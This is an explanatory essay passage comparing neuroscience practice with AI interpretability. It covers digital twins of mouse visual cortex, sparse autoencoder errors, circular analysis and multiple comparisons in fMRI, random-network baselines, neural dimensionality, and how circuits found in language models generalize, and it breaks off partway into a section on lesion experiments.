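The standard model did no better when researchers recorded cells less selectively. Köster and Olshausen (2013), in *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function*, placed 32-channel probes through all the layers of V1 in anaesthetised cats and modelled 103 cells. A flexible nonlinear model outperformed the linear filter in 94 of them, but its predictions of single responses were close to chance for most cells. In the input layer, 62% of cells were visually responsive by an admittedly arbitrary threshold, compared with 8% in the deepest layer. The sample still excluded cells that fired less than once a second, the group that Olshausen and Field had worried about most.

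### Digital twins of mouse visual cortex

Since then, researchers have largely replaced the hand-designed equations with deep networks trained on recordings. They call such a network a digital twin when it predicts the responses of particular neurons in particular animals. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues trained a shared network on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice watching natural videos, then fitted only its input and output stages to new mice. With less than half an hour of data from a new mouse, the median corrected correlation passed 0.65. In the mouse whose visual cortex was later mapped by electron microscopy, medians ranged from 0.58 to 0.76.

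Squaring these numbers gives about 34–58% of the explainable variance. This is not directly comparable with the 40% of 2005, because the species, recording methods and stimuli all differ. On identical mouse data, the new model was 25–46% more accurate than the previous best. It also predicted responses to unfamiliar kinds of stimuli, which is closer to the test Carandini and colleagues had set. After being fitted to 16 minutes of a new mouse's responses to natural video, it predicted responses to drifting striped patches with a median corrected correlation above 0.55, although no part of the network had trained on such patches.

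The twins also show that some of what researchers call noise follows the animal's own behaviour. The noise correction removes all variation in responses to repeats of the same stimulus, including this part. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice that could run on a wheel as they watched. From activity in the visual cortex alone, a model with 80 million parameters predicted running speed with a correlation of 0.75 and pupil size with a correlation of 0.76.

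The same model could also predict a neuron's activity from that of 256 other neurons. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with single responses without the video, and 0.37 with it. These scores look much lower than Wang and colleagues' because they are not corrected for noise. Part of the 0.29 must come from the video, because the other neurons also respond to it. Even so, movement does not explain most of what a typical neuron does. When Wang and colleagues removed the part of their network that received running speed and pupil size, accuracy fell by only 2.8%, though a signal that is weak in each neuron can still be easy to read from thousands of them.

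Carandini and colleagues wanted a model that predicts each neuron's responses and also describes compactly what the neuron computes. The standard model can be written in three lines but predicts poorly. A digital twin predicts better, but it has millions of parameters that nobody has explained. Willeke and colleagues acknowledge that such large models are difficult to interpret, which limits the biological insight they can provide.

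Better prediction does bring some understanding. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight types of network on the same recordings from freely moving mice, then tested whether a simple classifier could read basic visual properties from each network's internal activity. Networks that predicted the neurons better generally carried more readable information about contrast and orientation. But two networks with almost the same prediction scores, 0.527 and 0.533, differed considerably in how well a classifier could identify which of eight orientations a grating had, with 78% accuracy for the first and 61% for the second. We therefore cannot tell from prediction scores which network, if either, works like the mouse's cortex. The networks' internal units also don't correspond to particular cells, so researchers cannot simply switch off a unit to learn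 what silencing a neuron would do.

A digital twin is more useful for generating hypotheses. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used one to find neurons whose receptive fields have two parts, one selective for a fixed pattern and the other tolerant of variation. The team then tested the prediction in living mice. The result describes the neurons compactly, and it holds whether or not anyone can explain the network that suggested it. But the search has its own sampling bias. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* screened more than a million images per neuron on digital twins, but covered only neurons that the twins already predicted well.

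### Labels and leftovers in sparse autoencoders

Researchers who want to explain a network often start by naming its parts, much as Hubel and Wiesel did with neurons. *SAGE* (2025) describes a common form of sparse autoencoder, which computes each feature the way an ordinary unit computes its activation. This computation is the standard model of a simple cell without the squaring and normalization. Training penalizes both the error in reconstructing the original activations and the total feature activity.

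To label a feature, researchers collect the passages of text that activate it most and have a language model describe what they share, as in the examples in *Shaped SAEs* (2026). They don't have to search for active units with an electrode, because the computer records every feature on every input. But using only the top examples reintroduces a similar bias, because the label describes the feature's strongest responses. Its weaker responses also help reconstruct the activations and may occur in quite different contexts.

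The autoencoder also leaves part of the activations unexplained. Here researchers cannot blame noise, since the same input produces the same activations every time and all of the variance is explainable. Scores are often close to perfect, but they can be very misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied language models in which a few enormous activations place most of the variance along a single direction. If that direction holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

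unexplained share in all other directions ≈ overall unexplained share / (1 − w)

In the model Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.1% of the variance lies outside the dominant direction. The autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across the models tested, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%. Leaving the dominant direction out of training reduced this error by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% in the others. Large activations can also make the explained variance misleadingly low. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) found that in some layers of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one in a thousand tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) accounted for essentially all of the error.

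Variance may be the wrong thing to measure if the missing part does not affect the model's behaviour. Researchers can test this by replacing the activations with their reconstruction and checking how well the model predicts text. By this measure, the autoencoders in *Shaped SAEs* preserved 97–99% of the performance that the activations contribute. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a method whose reconstructions worked better than the original activations, because what it discarded was mostly irrelevant to the prediction. None of the methods it was compared with achieved this. However, a test that averages over ordinary text could miss a feature that matters only in rare cases.

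Some evidence suggests that the reconstruction error contains features the dictionary has missed. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work showing that a linear formula can predict much of this error from the activations. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) calls the error "dark matter" and attributes a significant part of it to features that the autoencoder has not learned. The error is comparable to the bursts of firing that the V1 models missed, except that researchers can retrieve all of the error and analyse it.

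A dictionary that reconstructs the activations perfectly might still contain the wrong features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows mathematically that the goal of reconstructing activations coincides with the goal of recovering the features that produced them only when very few features are active at once. Delisle and Tan found a practical sign of this problem. They trained autoencoders on GPT-2 several times from different random starting weights and ranked the features by how much ablating each one harmed the model. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run. Most of these features were different ways of dividing up the same dominant direction, and when Delisle and Tan left that direction out of training, at least 73% of the top features recurred in every model they tested.

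## Finding patterns by chance: circular analysis and false positives

A large dictionary of features creates another problem, because with enough features to choose from, a researcher will find one that matches almost any label by chance. Suppose 10,000 features take purely random values on 101 inputs, and a researcher looks for the one that best tracks some label, such as whether a sentence is about money. None of them has anything to do with the label. But chance correlations on 101 inputs have a standard deviation of

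1 / √(101 − 1) = 0.1

and the highest of 10,000 typically lies about 3.7 standard deviations above zero, at 0.37. A single feature chosen in advance would reach 0.37 by luck less than once in 10,000 tries, so the winner looks impressive. On 101 fresh inputs, its correlation with the label would be about zero, give or take 0.1.

The researcher could make two mistakes here. One is to conclude that the feature is related to the label without accounting for the other 9,999 tests. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. Researchers usually accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides this 5% by the number of tests, so a correlation here would have to exceed about 0.42.

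The other mistake is to report 0.37 as the strength of the relationship. This is circular analysis, which means using the same data both to select something and to measure it. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't prevent it. If a feature's true correlation with the label were 0.3, it would pass the corrected threshold only when chance raised the measured value above 0.42, so every significant result would overstate the correlation.

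Circular analysis can be hard to spot. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example in which researchers find that a manipulation doesn't change the average firing rate of a population of neurons, and then split the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The quiet neurons seem to become more active and the active ones quieter. But some neurons were in the quiet group only because they happened to fire little during the first measurement, and they would probably have fired more the next time even without the manipulation.

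### The dead salmon and double dipping

A typical functional MRI scan consists of about 130,000 small blocks called voxels, and researchers commonly run a separate test on each one. At a threshold of p < 0.001, a test has a one in a thousand chance of coming out positive when there is no effect, so a scan with no effect anywhere would still produce about 130 false positives. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) demonstrated this problem on a poster called *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, and later in an article with the same title. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. At p < 0.001, they found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

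They then tried two corrections. One limits the probability of any false positive in the scan, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the results. With either correction the activity disappeared, even when they relaxed the limit from the usual 5% to 25%. Every major analysis package already included such corrections. Yet Bennett and colleagues found that only 60–75% of the fMRI studies published in five journals in 2008 used one, depending on the journal. At one conference session, 9 of 42 researchers used one.

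*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) reviewed the 134 fMRI studies that five prestigious journals published in 2008 and found that 57 (42%) contained at least one circular analysis, which the paper also calls double dipping. Another 20 didn't describe their methods well enough to tell. The paper does not conclude that all the studies with circular analyses were wrong, because a study's main claim may not depend on the distorted result, and the distortion may be small.

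Circular analysis can distort results enormously. In one study, researchers analysed scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the data to select voxels that responded differently in different conditions. Then they split the data in two, trained a classifier on one half, and tested it on the other. It could tell which judgment a person was making, and what kind of object they were looking at, more than 90% of the time. Splitting the data didn't prevent circularity, because the researchers had already used the test half to select voxels. The results were just as good when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they selected voxels independently of the test data, accuracy fell to chance for the judgment and to about 75% for the kind of object, so the first result was an artefact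 and the second was real but exaggerated.

The same year, Edward Vul and colleagues criticised studies of emotion and personality, some of which reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and a personality score. They surveyed the researchers behind 55 such articles. More than half said that they had selected voxels whose correlations passed a threshold, then reported the average correlation of those same voxels. Matthew Lieberman and colleagues replied that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid test, and that the reported number merely describes what the search found. They accepted that this selection inflates the correlations, but estimated the bias at only about 0.12. The two sides disagreed about how large the inflation is and whether it undermines the claim that a correlation exists at all.

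### Corrections that fail and analyses that disagree

A correction works only if its assumptions about noise are right. *Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) tested the corrections in the three most common software packages. It analysed scans of healthy people at rest as if these people had been doing a task or belonged to two different groups, so any effect the software found would be a false positive. No more than 5% of the 3 million analyses should have found anything. Tests of individual voxels met this standard. But researchers often test clusters instead, checking whether a patch of neighbouring active voxels is larger than chance would produce. These tests gave far too many false positives, about 70% in the worst cases.

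A cluster test needs a threshold for counting a voxel as active. The standard formula for the size of chance clusters assumes that noise is equally smooth everywhere in the brain, and that the correlation between voxels falls off with distance like a bell curve. In real scans, smoothness varies and the correlation extends further. The formula still works fairly well with a threshold of p < 0.001, but with p < 0.01, noise forms large clusters much more often than the formula predicts.

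The 2016 paper stated that its results questioned the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, and many headlines implied that all of fMRI was suspect. According to Discover's *Cluster Failure*, Nichols later clarified that 40,000 was the total number of fMRI studies. In an erratum, the team changed the phrase to "a number of fMRI studies" and said the impact was likely limited to weakly significant results. They later estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 fMRI publications had used the most problematic setting, p < 0.01. Flandin and Friston replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (2017) that the method fails only with a low threshold, and that this was already well known and consistent with the theory behind it.

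Other critics questioned whether resting brains are a fair test. Everyone in an analysis had the same schedule of imaginary events, so if their brains happened to do something similar at the same moments, the effect would be real. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) gave each person a different random schedule and still found too many false positives. In one set of scans, however, fluctuations near a large vein did correlate with the imaginary schedules in many people. They caused false positives even in a test that doesn't rely on the faulty assumptions about smoothness. Cleaning the data brought that test's false positive rate down to 5%.

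Researchers can also disagree when they analyse the same data. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team reported whether the data supported each of nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams said yes, and for three others only about 6% did, but for the remaining five the share was between 21% and 37%. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%.

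The teams' maps of brain activity were more similar than their conclusions. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled the maps, they found evidence for four of the hypotheses, including three that most teams had reported as unsupported. For each hypothesis, at least four teams found a significant result. A researcher who tried many analyses and published only the best could therefore have reported support for any of the nine hypotheses, and correcting for the number of voxels would not have revealed the selective reporting.

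### What neuroscientists changed

Neuroscientists have slowly adopted many remedies. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier count in which 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction for multiple comparisons. Users of all three main software packages can now run permutation tests, which don't need the faulty assumptions about smoothness. In these tests, researchers repeatedly shuffle the data, for instance by randomly reassigning people to groups, and check how often the shuffled data give a result as strong as the real one.

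The standard remedy for circular analysis is to select voxels or neurons with one part of the data and measure the effect in another. To deal with disagreements between analyses, researchers increasingly share their data and run many analyses side by side. In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) released the results of 24 typical analyses of the same 1,080 people. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes methods for combining such results into one conclusion and applies these methods to the maps of 55 of the 70 teams.

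These remedies deal with noise and arbitrary choices. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes a kind of circularity that has little to do with either, in which researchers present a consequence of known facts as a new discovery. Rubinov estimates that this has affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks in a decade. New data would not expose the mistake, because the pattern is real. Rubinov proposes building the known facts into a benchmark model and checking whether the supposed discovery goes beyond what the model produces.

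### Networks with random weights

An obvious benchmark for an artificial network is the same network with random weights, which receives the same inputs but has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any case in which researchers analyse a system that lacks the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation.

The team demonstrated this with a BERT language model whose weights they had randomized. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, extracted the main directions of variation in each layer's activations, and tested whether each direction correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some correlations were significant at p < 0.05, though the team deliberately did not correct for the number of tests. A linear probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

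The paper separates four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample of inputs or the random seed, or ignores the number of tests | More data, repeated runs, corrections |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network badly | A different kind of explanation |
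| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Experiments that distinguish them, or fewer permitted explanations |
| Mismatch of measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | A comparison suited to the claim |

The team considers non-identifiability the deepest of these problems, but the random BERT illustrates estimation error and mismatch. Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove the weak correlations. The probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss, because the sentiment may really be readable from the activations, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the network computes it.

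The team therefore proposes comparing a trained network with randomized copies of itself instead of with guessing. The researcher applies the same analysis to B copies and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 copies does as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05.

This test made a large difference to three probing experiments. Probes for sentiment in trained BERT did better than chance at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on randomized copies only in the middle layers.

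The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using activations in the small language model Pythia-160m. The team kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomized only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and after passing through all the random layers, they still explained about 38%. The trained model did significantly better by its final layers. It had therefore learned something about geography beyond its embeddings, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

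### What a random network passes on

Random weights preserve a surprising amount because they usually transform information without destroying it. Suppose a layer's activations x are a sum of features, where each z is the strength of a feature and each d is its direction:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Multiplying x by a matrix W of random weights gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

Every feature now has a new direction but is active on exactly the same inputs as before. If one feature stands for the word "dreadful" and another for "wonderful", a probe can learn their new directions and use them to predict the sentiment of a review. Probe accuracy could therefore be the same for a network that had worked out the sentiment and one that merely passed on the words. The BERT result is compatible with trained BERT computing sentiment, but this probe can't establish whether it does.

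The same reasoning applies to sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized versions of the same models. A language model labelled 100 features sampled from each autoencoder in the usual way, then used each label to judge whether highlighted tokens in a passage activated the feature. Features scored as more interpretable when these judgments were more accurate.

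Features from trained and random models often got similar scores, especially in the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token in the trained model a new random vector every time it appeared, which removed any consistent structure from the input. The scores fell almost to chance. In the larger models, then, the score depended heavily on whether the input had structure, but hardly at all on whether the network had been trained.

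Features in the random models mostly responded to one token or a few at every depth, whereas features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues take this as a rough sign that those later features were more abstract. The usual score doesn't reflect this difference because a description as simple as "responds to the word *bank*" can be perfectly accurate.

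One could object that the autoencoders correctly found structure that came from the text. Language is naturally sparse, since any passage involves only a few of all possible words and concepts, and the random network preserved this sparsity in its activity. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility, and their experiments with small artificial data sets suggest that random networks may even make activity sparser. They criticize researchers who treat a high average score as evidence of learned computation, but they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models.

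The result also depends on the model and the subject matter. In the smallest models, random versions scored noticeably worse than trained ones, and earlier work on single-layer models also found a clear difference. Another earlier study found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful ideas in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may match the sparse structure of the input less closely than ideas in language do.

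Researchers can make other comparisons besides randomizing every weight. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the rest, as in the geography experiment, shows what the later layers add. Shuffling the labels shows whether a probe has found any relationship at all. An incomplete explanation can still pass such a test, as the label "the one-plus-one unit" from the small adding network probably would.

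Interpretability researchers can reduce estimation error far more easily than neuroscientists because they can usually run a network on as many new inputs as they like. With a million inputs instead of 101, the best of the 10,000 random features would have a correlation of about 0.004 with the label. But more data would not correct a mistaken claim about the random BERT. The words of a review carry information about its sentiment, so using a million reviews would only give a more precise estimate of the probe's accuracy. Similarly, a longer recording of the 6502 chip would only have made its misleading tuning curves more precise.

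## Simple tasks and the apparent simplicity of neural activity

Recording more neurons may not help if the animal is doing something very simple. Neuroscientists have often found that a handful of shared patterns account for most of the activity of hundreds of neurons. This could mean that the circuit computes in a simple way, or just that the researchers gave the animal a simple task.

The patterns usually come from principal component analysis. This method treats the firing rates of 100 neurons at one moment as a point in a state space with 100 axes, one per neuron. Over time, the point traces a path. The method finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Each direction is a fixed pattern of activity across the neurons, like the components that Jonas and Kording found in the chip, except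 that its entries can be negative. The variance along a direction is its eigenvalue. If the first three eigenvalues add up to nearly all the variance, researchers can replace the 100 firing rates with three numbers and lose very little.

The participation ratio turns a list of eigenvalues λ into a number of dimensions:

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give a participation ratio of 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 2. Three equal eigenvalues would give 3. Other researchers count the components needed to explain 90% of the variance. With eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1, all three are needed, because the first two explain only 83%.

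Both measures count straight axes, so they can overcount the dimensions of a folded or curved surface. The Transmitter gives the example of a printed sheet folded into a paper crane. Principal component analysis would find the crane's three dimensions, but the sheet has only two, and we would have to unfold it to read the text. Neural activity can also lie on a surface with few dimensions that curves through many more.

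### How a task limits dimensionality

*A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) collected 20 experiments on insects, rodents and monkeys. Each data set covered 20 to 993 neurons, not always recorded at the same time, and researchers had described their activity with 1 to 12 dimensions. Gao and colleagues argued that the tasks themselves could explain why the number of dimensions was so low.

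Suppose a monkey reaches for a target many times, and researchers average each neuron's activity over the repetitions. The reach lasts a time T, and the pattern of activity needs a time τ to change appreciably. The path through state space can therefore turn in a new direction only about T/τ times. If the monkey reaches in every direction around a circle, the same argument applies to the angle. Reaches in similar directions involve similar activity, and the pattern changes appreciably only over an angle of about Δ. Multiplying the two limits, with constants that come from the proof, gives what Gao and colleagues call the neural task complexity:

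√(2/π) × T/τ × √(2/π) × 2π/Δ = 4T / (τΔ)

They proved that the participation ratio cannot exceed this number, or the number of recorded neurons if that is smaller.

They then applied the formula to recordings from two monkeys that made reaches of about 600 milliseconds to eight targets. In monkey H, τ was 126 milliseconds and Δ was 1.82 radians, so the limit was 4 × 600 / (126 × 1.82) = 10.5. The measured dimensionality was 7.1, from 109 neurons. In monkey G, the limit was 8.6 and the measured value was 4.6, from 42 neurons. If the unrecorded neurons vary as smoothly as the recorded ones, recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in a macaque's motor cortex could not raise monkey H's value above 10.5. In support of this, discarding up to two-thirds of monkey H's neurons hardly changed the dimensionality, while analysing shorter stretches of the reach lowered it.

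A smooth random surface with no other structure reaches the limit, so it can serve as a null model. Low dimensionality is evidence about the circuit only if it is far below both the limit and the number of neurons. Gao and colleagues concluded that motor cortex was about as complex as the task allowed. That slightly overstates its complexity, since the measured values were about two-thirds and half of the limit, so the circuit may also have constrained the activity.

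Simple tasks also have the advantage that researchers can record fewer neurons. As long as activity is spread over many neurons, the number needed to recover the shape of its path grows only with the logarithm of the task complexity and of the total number of neurons. For reaches in three dimensions, Gao and colleagues estimated that the activity would have at most about 25 dimensions, and that recording 300 neurons would be enough to recover distances along the path to within 20%. A small recording can therefore show accurately what a circuit does in one task but little of what else it can do.

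### Thousands of images and a million neurons

A set of P stimuli can evoke at most P different average patterns, so one way to raise the limit is to show an animal far more stimuli. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) did this with thousands of natural images and large populations of neurons in awake mice. No small set of components dominated the responses, and the variance of the nth component fell roughly as 1/n. Natural images also follow a power law, but the neural power law remained after the team removed the one in the images. The variance fell off faster when the mice saw simpler sets of images.

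The number of dimensions in a spectrum like this depends heavily on how one counts them. If the 1/n rule holds over 1,000 components, the participation ratio is only 34, but it takes about 470 components to reach 90% of the variance. The small components are also the hardest to separate from noise. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* reanalysed the mouse responses with better estimators and found that the later components shrink faster than 1/n, so the early ones hold more of the variance. Still, some evidence suggests that the small components are more than noise. *Universal scale-free representations* (2024) found that variance in human brain scans follows a power law across four orders of magnitude of dimensions, and that the dimensions are largely the same in different people.

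In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024) imaged up to a million neurons across the cortex of mice that had no task and ran or groomed as they pleased. To avoid counting noise, they split the neurons into two groups, found patterns that varied together in both, and tested those patterns on time points not used to find them. The number of reliable dimensions grew with the number of neurons, with no sign of levelling off. Sixteen dimensions related to behaviour held about half of the variance. According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, the rest lay in thousands of dimensions that the team could not link to movement or sensory input. Alipasha Vaziri, who led the work, said the team did not know what these signals are for.

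This result does not necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, who predicted that dimensionality would stop growing for the average of a short, repeated task. Averaging removes the effects of anything that differs between repetitions, such as hunger or wandering attention. For an hour of free behaviour, with activity that takes a second to change, the formula for a single path would give a limit of about 2,900. The number of neurons would then be the tighter limit in most recordings, so dimensionality should keep growing as more neurons are recorded.

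### Is motor cortex really low-dimensional?

Some researchers have argued that activity in motor cortex is low-dimensional because of the cortex itself, and not only because the tasks are simple. *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* (2018) recorded monkeys as they performed several wrist tasks or grasped objects, and found that activity stayed in much the same few dimensions from task to task. *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* (2025) tested for shared dimensions by analysing tasks together. Three tasks that each involve five dimensions should give five in total if they share them all and fifteen if they share none. The dimensions changed substantially between tasks in premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, but not in primary motor cortex.

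Low-dimensional activity can also be useful. In *A Dynamical Basis Set for Generating Reaches*, Churchland and Cunningham (2014) rebuilt the activity of a shoulder muscle during 27 different reaches from only five underlying patterns, with a correlation of 0.98 to the real signal. This shows that a few patterns would be enough to control the muscle, though not that the cortex uses only a few. The best evidence for a real constraint on neural activity is a 2014 experiment by Patrick Sadtler and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues also cite. Monkeys moved a cursor directly with the activity of their motor cortex. When the researchers changed how that activity controlled the cursor, the monkeys adapted much more easily if they could use their existing patterns than if they had to produce new ones. The simplicity of the task cannot explain this difference, because the task was the same in both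 cases.

Churchland's group has since found much higher dimensionality. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* (Amematsro, Trautmann et al., 2025), two monkeys pushed forward on a fixed handle to steer a Pac-Man icon along a row of dots. The arm did not move, and only force in one direction mattered. But the task required different strategies, such as correcting errors when the row changed slowly and anticipating its shape when it changed fast. The team recorded 1,257 neurons in one monkey and 864 in the other, and needed more than 75 components to explain 90% of the variance. Estimates for arm reaches are usually about 10 to 12. The same analysis gave 4 for motor units, the groups of muscle fibres that single spinal neurons control, so the high number did not come from the muscle activity itself.

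Amematsro and colleagues also measured how much different parts of the task shared dimensions, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Slow waves of force and slow ramps scored 0.81 in both monkeys, but constant force and fast waves scored only 0.14 in one monkey and 0.35 in the other. The researchers suggest that earlier studies found preserved dimensions because their tasks required the same skills. This idea would reconcile most of the results, but it is based on two monkeys and one task, and it doesn't explain why Sadtler's monkeys found new patterns so hard to produce.

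The Pac-Man result is compatible with the limit on dimensionality, because τ and Δ describe how quickly neural activity changes, which nobody can work out from the movement alone. But the result makes estimating the limit for a new task from old recordings riskier, as Gao and colleagues did for reaches in three dimensions.

### Circuits found on narrow prompts

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, but a simple task still produces simple activity. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (2026) examined recurrent networks trained on a common set of cognitive tasks and found that their activity lay on surfaces of only two or three dimensions. The networks had to represent little more than the angle of the response, which requires a ring, and switch that representation on and off.

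Language models can do far more than this, but researchers often study them with equally narrow inputs. In a well-known result from 2024, a single direction in a chatbot's activations controlled whether it refused a request. To find it, researchers average the activations on prompts the model should refuse and subtract the average on harmless ones. This always gives one direction, however many mechanisms are involved. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure with 11 sets of prompts, including crime, hate speech, questions with missing information and requests for things the model can't do. The resulting directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. They were clearly related, but the direction for harmful requests was not a direction for refusal in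 general.

Circuits depend on the prompts as well. Researchers usually generate prompts from a template, a sentence with slots for different words. They score how much each connection between the model's components contributes to the right answer, average the scores over all the prompts, and keep the top connections as the circuit. They then replace the activations outside the circuit with those from a contrasting prompt and calculate

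faithfulness = (circuit's score − baseline) / (full model's score − baseline)

where the baseline is the score when they replace the activations inside the circuit too. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits still work when the prompt changes. They created 32 variants of four standard tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tried it on others. Of 136 pairs of circuits, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. A circuit they found in Qwen2.5-7B with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The overall count somewhat overstates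 the problem, because any drop larger than the noise counted as a failure. Even the pairs that failed in both directions typically shared 45% of their combined connections, compared with 54% for those that transferred both ways.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a sharper split in how GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "the book on the table". The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. In one case, they patched in a circuit from another prompt to encourage plural verbs, and the model favoured singular ones instead. Training models with mostly zero weights, which produces smaller circuits, did not clearly help, because circuits for different templates overlapped more but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. Since nobody can try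 every template, Wu and colleagues doubt that researchers can ever find the complete circuit for a task.

That conclusion may be too pessimistic. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for the same kind of grammatical agreement, and this one does carry over to other templates and to natural sentences. It accounted for 83% of the behaviour on the original template and 81–88% after every change to it except adding an adverb before the verb. Copying activations from the other templates into the simplest one also worked, but the reverse did not work well. Researchers therefore have to measure how far each circuit generalizes.

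Sometimes a circuit that fails to generalize is still an accurate description, because the model fails to generalize too. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compared sums written in numerals with the same sums written in words. Models that did not use their numeral circuit on a problem written in words almost always got it wrong, although using the circuit did not guarantee a correct answer.

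Interpretability researchers can broaden their inputs much more easily than neuroscientists can train a monkey on new tasks, but pooling all the inputs into one data set can make separate mechanisms look like a single circuit. Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed addition with the task about boxes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the boxes task, and the boxes circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on the mixed data scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes task, as well as or better than the separate circuits did on their own tasks. This circuit was mostly a combination of the other two, but researchers could not have told that from its faithfulness. Rai and colleagues therefore suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one, finding a circuit for each group, and testing it on the other groups.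 They treat the groups only as hypotheses about which prompts share a mechanism.

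## Silencing parts of a circuit

Researchers calculate a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it. Ablation follows the logic of lesion experiments, which neuroscientists have relied on for more than a century. The result of silencing part A of a brain is not enough on its own to show whether A helps compute a behaviour, but researchers conclude that it does if the behaviour fails, and that A is not involved if the behaviour survives.

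| Result | What the researcher must also assume | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour fails | The silencing affected only A; the other parts worked as before; A gives them information, and not just something they need in order to work at all | A does some of the computing |
| The behaviour survives | No other part was already doing the same job, and none took it over | A is not involved |

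Any of these assumptions can be false. A lesion may cut nerve fibres that merely pass through A. The drug muscimol avoids this problem because it silences the cell bodies of neurons but not passing fibres. A failed behaviour shows that the animal needed A at that moment, but reveals little about what A does. The animal also needed its heart, just as all three games needed many of the 6502 chip's transistors.

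### When either of two pathways is enough

Suppose that a signal can travel along two pathways, P and Q, and that an animal responds if at least one of them works.

| P | Q | Response |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 1 |
| silenced | intact | 1 |
| intact | silenced | 1 |
| silenced | silenced | 0 |

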